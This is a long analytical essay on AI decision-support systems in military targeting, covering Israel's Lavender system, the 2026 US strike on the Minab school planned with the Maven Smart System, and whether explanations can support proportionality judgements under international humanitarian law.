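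With 90% accuracy, the list would contain 33,300 real militants. That is more than the 25,000 to 30,000 people in Hamas's military wing, according to pre-war US and Israeli estimates reported by The Guardian. Lavender also looked for members of Islamic Jihad, so the figures don't strictly conflict. But even on the higher estimate, it would have had to find every Hamas fighter and at least 3,300 from Islamic Jihad. It seems more likely that the army was counting more people as militants. B. said the army sometimes used a broader definition that included police officers and civil defence workers.

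More careful reviews would have taken a lot of work, but perhaps less than one might expect. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,170 hours, which a hundred reviewers working ten hours a day could finish in just over six days. At 20 seconds per name, they would need about two hours. Kochavi said the army's target division had hundreds of officers and soldiers, although many of them may have lacked the training for this work or had other duties.

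Ten minutes may also be too short to establish that someone is a militant. If a proper investigation took two hours per person, checking the list would take 74,000 hours, or 74 days for the same hundred reviewers. The army would then have to hire many more people, shorten the list or accept the errors.

The number of names alone doesn't explain why B. spent 20 seconds on each. If "dozens" means 36 names a day, he spent 12 minutes a day checking them. At ten minutes each, the checks would have taken six hours, though he may have needed that time for other steps in planning a strike.

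### What an explanation could have changed

If Lavender had shown B. an explanation with each name, he would have had 20 seconds to listen to a voice and read the explanation. In that time he could have read perhaps one line, but not a paragraph.

A well-chosen line of explanation might still have helped. A counterfactual could show, for instance, that the score would fall from 85 to 30 without the phone's call history. B. would then know that the case depended almost entirely on the phone, and could ask who was using it now.

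But he couldn't answer that question from the explanation. "In contact with four known militants" might accurately explain the score, but it would read the same whether the militant still had the phone or had given it to his son. The analyst looking at the pipe truck has the same problem with "long tube on vehicle bed". B. would need independent evidence, such as an earlier recording of the militant's voice, or at least the date when someone last confirmed who used the number. The raw intelligence may have contained some of this, but the officers said nobody required them to open it.

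More evidence about the person wouldn't settle every case. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left years ago, counts as an operative. These cases are ambiguous in the same way as the biographies that fitted two professions. Another source said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers, which made the system more likely to mark civilians. An explanation of a single score probably wouldn't reveal this problem, which the people who approved the system for general use needed to know about.

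Even with enough time and evidence, the officers would have had little incentive to reject a name. A source in the target division told +972 Magazine, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds can approve 180 names an hour, while one who takes ten minutes can approve at most six. If one name in ten is wrong, the slower reviewer catches about one wrong name every 100 minutes but looks 30 times less productive.

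This kind of over-reliance differs from automation bias, because the officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong. One officer said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", so an officer who was unsure about a particular person could still go ahead. An explanation can correct a false belief about a recommendation, but these officers would have approved some names despite their doubts. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked fitting intentions.

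An explanation could even have made matters worse. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. A written reason in every file would have strengthened that impression, even if nobody had checked the reasons.

Changing how the army judged its reviewers would probably have done more. For example, it could have mixed the names of known civilians into the queue and assessed reviewers on how many of those names they rejected. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use. The army could have used records of rejected names to correct it.

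### Who set the pace

There is a strong case that most of this time pressure was induced. The officers described attacks on junior militants at home, usually at night, and said that in most cases no military activity was taking place there. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when a target entered his house. The army then had a real deadline, because he might leave. But it could have checked whether he was a militant before it started tracking him, days earlier.

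Much of the pressure seems to have come from above. Ben Daniel, citing the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, describes a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war at which the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When he heard that the army didn't have that many approved targets, he said he didn't care about targets and told it to bring down buildings. This is a second-hand report in an opinion essay, but it fits what B. said about the demand for more names. The pace could also change, since the officers said that the army later stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure. E. said that the army wanted to save bombs.

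The military reply is that speed saves lives and wins wars. A militant who survives the first week may hide in a tunnel and later fire on advancing troops. A slow campaign also gives the enemy time to regroup and exposes soldiers and civilians to attack for longer. The commander of Unit 8200 similarly argued in his book that people are a "bottleneck" and can never produce enough targets in a war. One of the six officers defended Lavender on similar grounds, saying that checking was worthwhile for a senior commander, but that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target".

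This argument is much stronger for some targets than for others. Delaying a strike on a rocket crew for ten minutes could get people killed. But B. said that some of the people Lavender marked didn't really endanger soldiers, and another officer called the junior militants "garbage targets". The army could have investigated the most dangerous people first and left the rest until there was time. It could also have assigned more reviewers.

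B. offered a different defence, saying that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". Longer reviews by grieving and angry people might not have been fairer. But people in the same state of mind also decided how low to set the threshold and whether to bomb a junior militant at home, and Lavender's lack of emotion did not restrain those decisions.

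The IDF says that an analyst examines every target independently, so it already accepts that there should be time to do this. It does not officially use the need for speed to justify 20-second reviews.

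## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school

US commanders also said that people checked and approved every target when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. On the first morning, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was on a US target list, apparently because a database still listed the building as part of a naval base.

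### From a detection to a strike

CENTCOM planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank. CENTCOM's version already combined 179 sources of data in 2024. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, people use the software roughly like this:

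1. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in satellite or drone images and puts a yellow box around it.
2. An analyst checks the model's label.
3. An operator selects the target on a map.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, and the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The operator picks one and orders the strike.
6. The operator watches the effects through drone or satellite feeds.

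The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

Planning a whole campaign involves more people than the demonstrations show. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places not to strike. A specialist then matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and other staff turn the results into a war plan and orders for units. Maven speeds up at least some of these stages.

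The language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude, although the government had just decided to phase it out in a dispute over limits on its use. CSIS lists tools that let staff ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with access to military information and build new functions without writing code. A former technology chief of the programme said language models can also suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, a 50-minute task would take one minute, though it isn't clear which tasks the official meant.

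Accounts differ on whether Claude helped choose targets. Defense One describes it as an interface that connects Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. But Lyngaas, a CNN reporter, cites several sources who said tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Even a model that only summarises documents can affect the decision. If it condenses a file to three lines and leaves out the date of a photograph, the reader cannot tell that the photograph is old.

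CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps matched the performance of a renowned targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2,000, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. A cell of 20 that never had to collect any data would still have only a third as much time for analysis. These figures are rough, and the software does some of the analysis itself, but they suggest that the smaller cell cuts the total time people spend on analysis as well as on collecting data.

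### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. A day has 86,400 seconds. If one person had approved all the targets in turn during that day, the time for each would have been

86,400 / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

That would be enough for the 25-second comparison of launcher pictures in the earlier example, but not for a search through old intelligence files.

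The staffing levels in this table are invented, and there is no reason to think that CENTCOM worked this way. A military can divide a target list among several cells and review much of it before the war starts. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that human reviewers would have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

| Arrangement | Average time per target |
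|---|---|
| One approver, 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Ten cells working in parallel, 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, 48 hours | 58 minutes |

The real average could fall inside or outside this range. A single target may also include several buildings. At Minab, the strikes hit at least five buildings, so 14 minutes for the whole compound would have left less than three minutes for each.

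A former official told the Washington Post that the top approver is usually a three-star commander. A commander who approves hundreds of targets has to trust that the staff have checked each one.

The first day was also much busier than the rest of the campaign. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, a third of the first day's total.

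### How the school stayed on the list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post analysed satellite images and found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, the school had its own entrance by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

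But the US target database did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains it, and each location has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for Minab was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's own intelligence staff.

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times coverage, reports that the analyst recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. Senator Kaine's office complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the military kept revalidating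 the school as a legitimate target despite the analyst's concerns.

US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. It remains unclear whether CENTCOM took this step. Three people who know the process told the Washington Post that staff may not have vetted older targets again, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Staff had also added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack.

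According to Albergotti, a reviewer who noticed something odd would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which would probably have shown the new walls. But a reviewer who saw only the old information had little reason to ask for one.

The military's no-strike lists, which cover places such as schools and hospitals, were also out of date. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said this was well known while he was there. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the center was updating the lists until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said no civilian-harm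 official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

A full team might still have missed the school, since the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years before the cuts. But the cuts removed people whose job was to look for civilians, while most of the others involved were preparing strikes.

Bloomberg's sources added that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site. It did not.

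### The death toll and the unreleased report

Published death tolls vary, partly because early figures came from Iranian state media and outside researchers could not visit the site. Michigan Public (2026), carrying a report by the US broadcaster NPR, gave at least 165 deaths. The Washington Post gave at least 175, and Egypt Independent, citing state media, gave 182 (168 children and 14 adults). In April, the local prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils.

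Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the death toll at 168 at most. Elsewhere, its record gives a minimum of 152, apparently the number it could match to the prosecutor's count. The true toll is probably close to 156 or 157.

*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a commentary on Duke University's website, criticises the New York Times for calling the school a girls' school and insisting on 175 deaths. It also criticises the UN for asserting that at least 165 schoolgirls died, a claim academics then repeated. The criticism is fair, because boys and girls attended the school on separate floors, and 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys.

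*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the strike by 26 November 2026. A preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible within two weeks of the strike, and investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official said the delay after April was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

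Until the report appears, most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their agencies.

### Human error or over-reliance on AI

Many people suspected AI soon after the strike. Officials told the New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause and suggested human error, according to Gizmodo. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They said AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information. An internet search might have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

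Bloomberg gave a different account in September, in which investigators reportedly found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, but Crust News also mentions over-reliance on AI in its account of Bloomberg's later report. Palantir told Bloomberg that the data in Maven, and the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence, were not its responsibility. It also said that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

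These accounts can all be partly true. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and no published account suggests that AI wrote it. Staff could still have relied on Maven too much if they skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. Palantir could also be right that nobody had asked it to build that check.

If so, the case closely resembles the gap in responsibility between programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described. CENTCOM's staff expected a warning that Palantir didn't think its software had to give. A note on the screen saying that Maven had not checked the age of the intelligence would have taken a second or two to read.

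This would be an unusual form of over-reliance, because staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, whereas people in the experiments with aliens and hotel reviews followed bad advice they were shown. It isn't publicly known whether Maven recommended the school. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested and ranked targets for the campaign, but a former senior defense official told the paper that the site was probably on a much older list. In March, members of Congress asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target, according to Common Dreams. Neither answer is clear from the published accounts.

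### A faithful explanation of a false record

Suppose that Maven did recommend the building and gave a perfectly faithful explanation, listing the three reasons that actually led to the recommendation: "Revolutionary Guard naval facility, not on the no-strike list, matches the priority given to naval targets." A reviewer who read it would still have approved a strike on a school, because the building was no longer a naval facility and the no-strike list was out of date.

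A faithful explanation doesn't show whether the software's data was right. With the pipe truck, an explanation that drew attention to the bare ground could expose a flaw in the classifier. But at Minab, the software could have worked as intended and still recommended the school based on incorrect data, a problem that better research on faithful explanations would not solve.

Feature attribution would have given the database entry a high score, which might only have made the entry look important. A counterfactual could have been slightly more useful if it showed that the recommendation depended entirely on one entry, because the reviewer might then have wondered how reliable that entry was. To find out, they would have needed its provenance, which records where the information came from, how old it was and who last checked it.

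For example, a screen could have shown the entries below. They are invented, except for the imagery's age of seven years, which the New York Times reported, according to The Decoder.

| Provenance shown | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|
| Labelled a naval facility in 2012 | The label may be out of date |
| Latest image from 2019 | The site may have changed since |
| Last review in 2025, database entry only | The last reviewer did not look at a new image |

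This might well have prompted someone to look again. A UN fact-finding mission later described the school as "clearly identifiable", according to Crust News, although the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

But the age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. An image that was seven years old in 2026 would date from about 2019, when the school already had a separate entrance, painted walls and a football pitch. If the reported date is right, the image should have shown signs of a school, and the label was more out of date than the image. Reviewers couldn't have learned this from the image's date alone, so they also need to see when someone last compared the label with the image.

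The date of the last check can also be misleading. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, so a screen showing "validated last month" would have made the target look safer to strike. Even several reviewers give little protection if they all use the same source. Three people who each independently catch half of all errors will together miss one in eight, but if they all rely on the same false entry, they may all miss the error.

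Provenance also wouldn't have shown the analyst's note from 2019, because the note was in a separate system and someone would first have had to connect the two. Some targeting experts have proposed that software should compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. A reviewer would then learn that the building might be a school, whereas provenance would show only that the entry was old.

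Warnings about old data could also become so common that people stop reading them. US target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets have old imagery and six of those 600 are civilian buildings. A warning on all 600 would be useful in only one of every hundred cases. If the software gave a stronger warning whenever an old entry conflicted with a map or business listing, people would have fewer of these warnings to check, and a larger share would matter.

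### Whether anyone had time to check

Nobody could have done much about a provenance warning in 86 seconds. If it takes ten minutes per target to compare the old image with a recent one and search public records, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Ten people, the former size of CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, could have finished in less than two ten-hour days, while the one remaining person would have needed almost 17.

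Checking all 13,000 targets in the same way would have taken about 2,170 hours, which six people could have covered by working ten hours a day throughout the 38-day campaign. Some targets would have needed more than these checks, and staff might have had to wait for a new satellite image. Still, the checks would have required few people for an operation of that size.

There was also plenty of time to check the school before the campaign, because the building was a fixed target and the analyst had noticed the change seven years earlier. Even in the final 48 hours, a reviewer with the right information could have asked for another check. Bloomberg's sources said that an order in late February for an extensive assault left staff with much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. The United States decided when to attack and how many targets to strike on the first day, so most of this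 time pressure was induced.

Militaries have good reasons to want speed in a war. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, was among the first day's targets, and a delay could have given him time to leave or Iran's forces time to disperse. Pilots facing a missile need information within seconds, and Brennan cites an Air Force commander who said that AI cut the time needed to send intelligence about threats to aircraft from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

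But the military could have left one doubtful building off the list without delaying the rest of the attack. In July, Cooper reportedly told officials in Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, so there would have been time to return to that building later.

Someone also needed the authority to remove the building and a reason to look for such errors. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He said that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised a similar concern about human approval.

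After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people missed. It could catch another case like Minab if it has access to the missing information. But staff who expected such warnings before the feature existed will have a better reason to rely on them, and may check even less when no warning appears. CENTCOM could test this by adding known false entries to its training exercises and measuring how many the software flags and how many of the rest staff catch.

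## Explaining a proportionality judgement

The Minab strike seems to have raised no question of proportionality. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, points out in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the school itself was apparently the target, so the deaths were not a side effect of an attack on the naval base next to it. The failure was in checking a fact. When civilians are close to a genuine military target, commanders still need accurate facts, but someone also has to decide how much civilian harm is too much.

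### The rule and the reasonable commander

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property.

The best-known test for applying the rule comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops surrounded Sarajevo. According to the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the UN tribunal's digest of the judgement, the test is whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually speak of a "reasonable commander" instead, a phrase that goes back to a 2000 report to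 the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

The test concerns what the attacker could foresee. A commander who reasonably expected two deaths has not broken the rule if a gas tank they didn't know about explodes and kills twenty people, but a commander who expected a massacre has broken it even if the bomb fails to explode. The commander's view must also be one that a reasonable person with the same information could hold. The Galić judges found that the attackers in one shelling could clearly have expected excessive civilian harm, even though half the victims were soldiers.

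The test also covers how the commander used the information. If a screen could have shown in ten seconds that the number of residents was a guess, a court might well ask why the commander didn't look.

### A rocket store under a block of flats

In a hypothetical case, an armed group keeps 60 rockets in the basement of a block of flats. It is 10 p.m. on Monday. A brigade will cross a nearby river at dawn on Wednesday, and its commander expects the group to fire the rockets at the crossing. An aircraft with a large bomb is available now. The rockets are a lawful target, but the residents are civilians and keep their protection even though the group hid rockets beneath them.

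Before such a strike, military staff normally carry out a collateral damage estimate. In a simplified version, the software takes each building within reach of the blast, multiplies the number of people inside by each person's chance of dying, and adds up the results:

expected deaths = Σ nⱼ × pⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of people in building j and pⱼ is each person's chance of dying. The first number may come from a table of typical population densities, which US forces have used to predict how many civilians will be in an area. The second depends on the weapon, the distance from the explosion and how solid the building is. Suppose the block has 100 residents and 90 are at home at 10 p.m. If the bomb gives each of them a 40% chance of dying and does no serious harm next door, the estimate is 90 × 0.40 = 36 deaths.

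The figure of 36 is an input to the commander's judgement. It leaves out injuries and the loss of 100 people's homes, both of which the rule covers, and it doesn't measure what the strike would achieve. These models also often omit secondary explosions, a serious gap when the target is a room full of rockets. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a commentary on a report about military decision support, accepts that commanders may take such estimates into account but says they can't replace the legal judgement.

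The US military has used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior officer. It was reportedly 30 in the Iraq war. With a cut-off of 30, the commander would have to refer the Monday strike to a more senior officer but could approve one with an estimate of 12. The cut-off did not settle whether a strike was lawful. Twelve deaths would be excessive for a crate of rifles, and a senior officer could reasonably approve a strike above the cut-off if the target were important enough. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

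### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact about the Monday strike and keeps the rest.

| Change | People inside | Estimated deaths | Military advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 36 | Protects Wednesday's crossing |
| Strike at 11 a.m. on Tuesday | 30 | 12 | The same, if the rockets are still there |
| Smaller weapon | 90 | 9 | Some rockets may survive |
| Warning, after which 80% leave | 18 | 7 | The group may remove some rockets |
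| Crossing postponed by a week | 90 | 36 | Less reason to strike tonight |

Waiting 13 hours cuts the estimated deaths by two thirds, and the brigade loses little by it unless the group is about to move the rockets. It is hard to see how a reasonable commander could bomb on Monday night without evidence of such a move. The strike might be unlawful even if 36 deaths were not excessive. Under the duty of precautions, as the ICTY describes it, attackers must choose means that minimise the harm before they judge whether the remaining harm would be excessive.

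The smaller weapon gives each resident a 10% chance of dying instead of 40%. But suppose it has a one-in-three chance of setting off the rockets and bringing down the building, which would kill 36 people. The expected number of deaths is then (2/3 × 9) + (1/3 × 36) = 18, twice the figure in the table.

A warning reduces the estimate of civilian deaths most. The law requires an effective warning when circumstances permit, but a warning also gives the group time to carry rockets out. If the group removes half of them, the brigade still faces 30 rockets on Wednesday. The residents who stay may be those who can't manage the stairs, and a commander who knows this can't treat their deaths as their own choice.

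Postponing the crossing leaves the estimate at 36 but greatly changes the judgement. The store will be just as dangerous next week, so the strike still has some value. But the commander now has a week to arrange an evacuation, find the launchers or choose another place to cross. A strike that was arguably proportionate on Monday evening may be clearly excessive an hour later because brigade headquarters made a decision unrelated to the block.

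### Why a formula does not settle it

A programmer could try to write the rule as a test under which an attack is unlawful if

H > k × A

where H is the expected harm, A is the anticipated advantage and k is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify. For the Tuesday strike, H is 12 deaths. Suppose the programmer gives A a value of 5. If k is 2, the limit is 10 and the strike is unlawful. If k is 3, the limit is 15 and the strike is lawful. The treaty supplies neither A nor k, so the programmer has made the legal decision by choosing them.

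Harm and advantage are hard to compare because harm is counted in deaths, injuries and ruined homes, and the advantage in rockets that don't hit a bridge. Setting any exchange rate between them requires a judgement about what a life is worth. The value of A also changes with the wider operation, as the postponed crossing shows, and the strike software may have no information about that operation.

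H is uncertain as well. A certain loss of 9 lives has the same average as a one-in-ten chance of losing 90, but many people would find one much worse than the other, and the treaty does not specify how to compare them. It also does not define "excessive". One expert commentary interprets it as a "significant imbalance", but that phrase does not specify how large the imbalance must be.

Reasonable commanders may therefore disagree about the Tuesday strike without breaking the law. But some strikes would be excessive by any reading, such as bombing the block at night to destroy three rifles.

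### What three explanations would reveal

Suppose a company nevertheless sells the brigade a tool, trained on past strikes, that labels attacks "proportionate" or "excessive". It labels the Tuesday strike with the large bomb "proportionate".

With feature attribution, the screen might show +0.35 for the crossing on Wednesday, +0.20 for the number of rockets and −0.25 for the 30 people inside. The commander could see that the tool had taken the residents into account, and which facts to check first. But these scores give no reason to think 0.25 is the right weight for 30 people in danger. They result from the model's training, and a perfectly faithful explanation would still report them if the model undervalued civilians.

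A counterfactual would be more useful. It might show that the label would change to "excessive" if more than 50 people were inside. At a 40% chance of death, that is 20 deaths, so the commander would learn that the tool's limit for destroying this store is 20 civilian deaths. The counterfactual would not show whether that limit is right, but the commander could compare it with their own view and ask where it came from. The commander would also learn that the number of residents at home could change the label. If a liaison officer then mentions that the schools are closed on Tuesday and 60 people will be at home, the estimate rises to 24 deaths and the label changes.

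The written rationale might read: "Expected casualties are limited, and the strike removes a serious threat to the crossing." This looks the most like a legal judgement but gives the commander the least to check, because it would read equally well whether 12 or 24 deaths were expected. A language model could also generate the opposite rationale, that the harm to families is grave and the brigade can protect its crossing by other means, just as ChatGPT could label the same hotel review genuine or fake.

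The tool's rationale in the strike file could also be mistaken for the commander's own reasoning. The legal test concerns what a person expected and why that person thought the harm acceptable. Those reasons don't exist until the commander has made that judgement, so no explanation of the tool's output can supply them.

### The parts that an explanation can support

It helps to split the judgement into the questions that evidence can answer and the one that it can't.

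| Part of the judgement | What a screen could usefully show | In the rocket case |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The evidence, its source and its age | Who saw the rockets, and when |
| Uncertainty | A range, and what the model leaves out | 9 deaths, or 36 if the rockets explode |
| Alternatives | Other times, weapons and targets | Waiting until 11 a.m. |
| Weighing | The earlier answers, side by side | Whether 12 deaths are excessive |

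An explanation could help correct one of the facts that a commander weighs. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German defence company and a research institute, describes software for a submarine's periscope that can't classify a boat as military or civilian. A heat map shows that a harpoon on the deck raised the software's military score. The user recognises a fishing boat and can discount the score. The scenario is imagined and includes no evidence from real users.

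In another, more worrying scenario in the white paper, a chat-style assistant helps an operator find an eligible target while "implicitly considering" the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. If the assistant applies those rules without showing this, the operator may not realise that it has already made part of the judgement. It would be safer for the assistant to list each rule, the facts it applied the rule to, and anything left for a person to decide.

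Software can also search for facts that nobody thought to ask about. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that looks for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen distance of a target. It always checks the no-strike list, and users can add other sources, such as phone locations or recent photographs. In the rocket case, it might find a clinic on the ground floor. Users choose the distance, so a search within 50 metres would miss a hospital 60 metres away.

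### A proportionality score from a simulation

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) compute a score for proportionality itself rather than only estimating harm. In their simulated mission, a cyberattack would disable a coastal city's air-defence network for an hour so that aircraft could get through. It might also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping. A human operator and an AI system have an hour to assess whether the attack would be proportionate.

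The model tracks six quantities: the operator's expertise, the AI's competence, how far the two share the same picture of the situation, the operator's trust in the AI, the AI's authority and the operator's workload. Each has an equation for how it changes. For the AI's authority U, it is

rate of change of U = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

where T is trust, S is the shared picture and σ is the uncertainty of the surroundings. The starting values are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The rate is therefore 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI's authority begins by rising.

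The proportionality score was slightly positive for roughly the first half of the hour (44% of it, or about 26 minutes). Then trust collapsed, the AI lost its authority and the score fell below zero. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the attack failed the legal test and that the team should delay, abandon or re-plan it.

The 44% is a share of simulated time, not the probability that the attack was lawful or the share of real attacks that would pass. Maathuis and Cools set the starting values themselves, and different values could presumably produce a very different percentage. They describe no human participants and do not give the formula for the score. A share of time is also an odd legal measure, because a commander has to judge a particular attack at a particular moment.

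A more basic problem is that the military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so an attack becomes less valuable when the operator stops trusting the AI. In the rocket case, the 60 rockets would become less of a threat to the crossing in the model because the commander had stopped trusting the AI. In reality, disabling an air-defence network is worth the same whether or not the operator trusts the AI.

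The model's treatment of explanations is also puzzling, because its equation for trust subtracts a term called EQ. If EQ stands for explanation quality, better explanations lower trust, yet the text presents the term as a guard against poorly justified recommendations. This may be a misprint. The model could still serve its wider purpose of helping researchers think about how trust and workload affect a team, but it provides no evidence that anyone can calculate proportionality.

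### The case against computing the judgement

Taylor Kate Woodcock, who recorded the panel on decision support, makes a more general argument in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024). Woodcock argues that systems that recommend an answer on proportionality are unfit for purpose, because the way they produce it differs substantively from how a person makes a legal judgement. The judgement depends on context, compares things that have no common measure and involves the moral value of human life. A machine-learning model would rate the rocket store by its statistical resemblance to earlier strikes. A commander who relied on the rating would no longer be doing the weighing that the law assigns to a person.

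Lawyers and commanders also reason from past cases, so a model's reliance on resemblance to earlier cases doesn't disqualify it by itself. The training labels are a bigger problem. A model trained on the strikes that commanders approved will learn what commanders approve, so if they approved too many strikes on blocks of flats, its ratings will favour such strikes too. As with Lavender's training data, an explanation of a single rating probably won't reveal the problem. Training on court judgements would avoid this, but few courts have ruled on individual strikes.

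Woodcock also warns about systems that only supply information, because their errors, biases and opacity can shape the legal reasoning that follows. If the software reports 30 people in the block when there are 60, the commander may weigh the strike carefully and still reach the wrong answer. But a human scout can also miscount, so this seems to be a reason to check the software's information rather than do without it.

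Drawing on reports about the Israeli military's systems since October 2023, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software increasingly identifies, selects and nominates targets rather than merely helping people to decide. This, they argue, can constrain or exclude people before the formal decision. In the rocket case, the commander is asked about the block of flats because a system put it on the list. The same system might have passed over the launchers, which could be standing in an empty field. An explanation of why the block scored highly would not mention a better target that the commander never saw. The Israeli military disputes many details of the reports, but this risk exists in any system that ranks targets.

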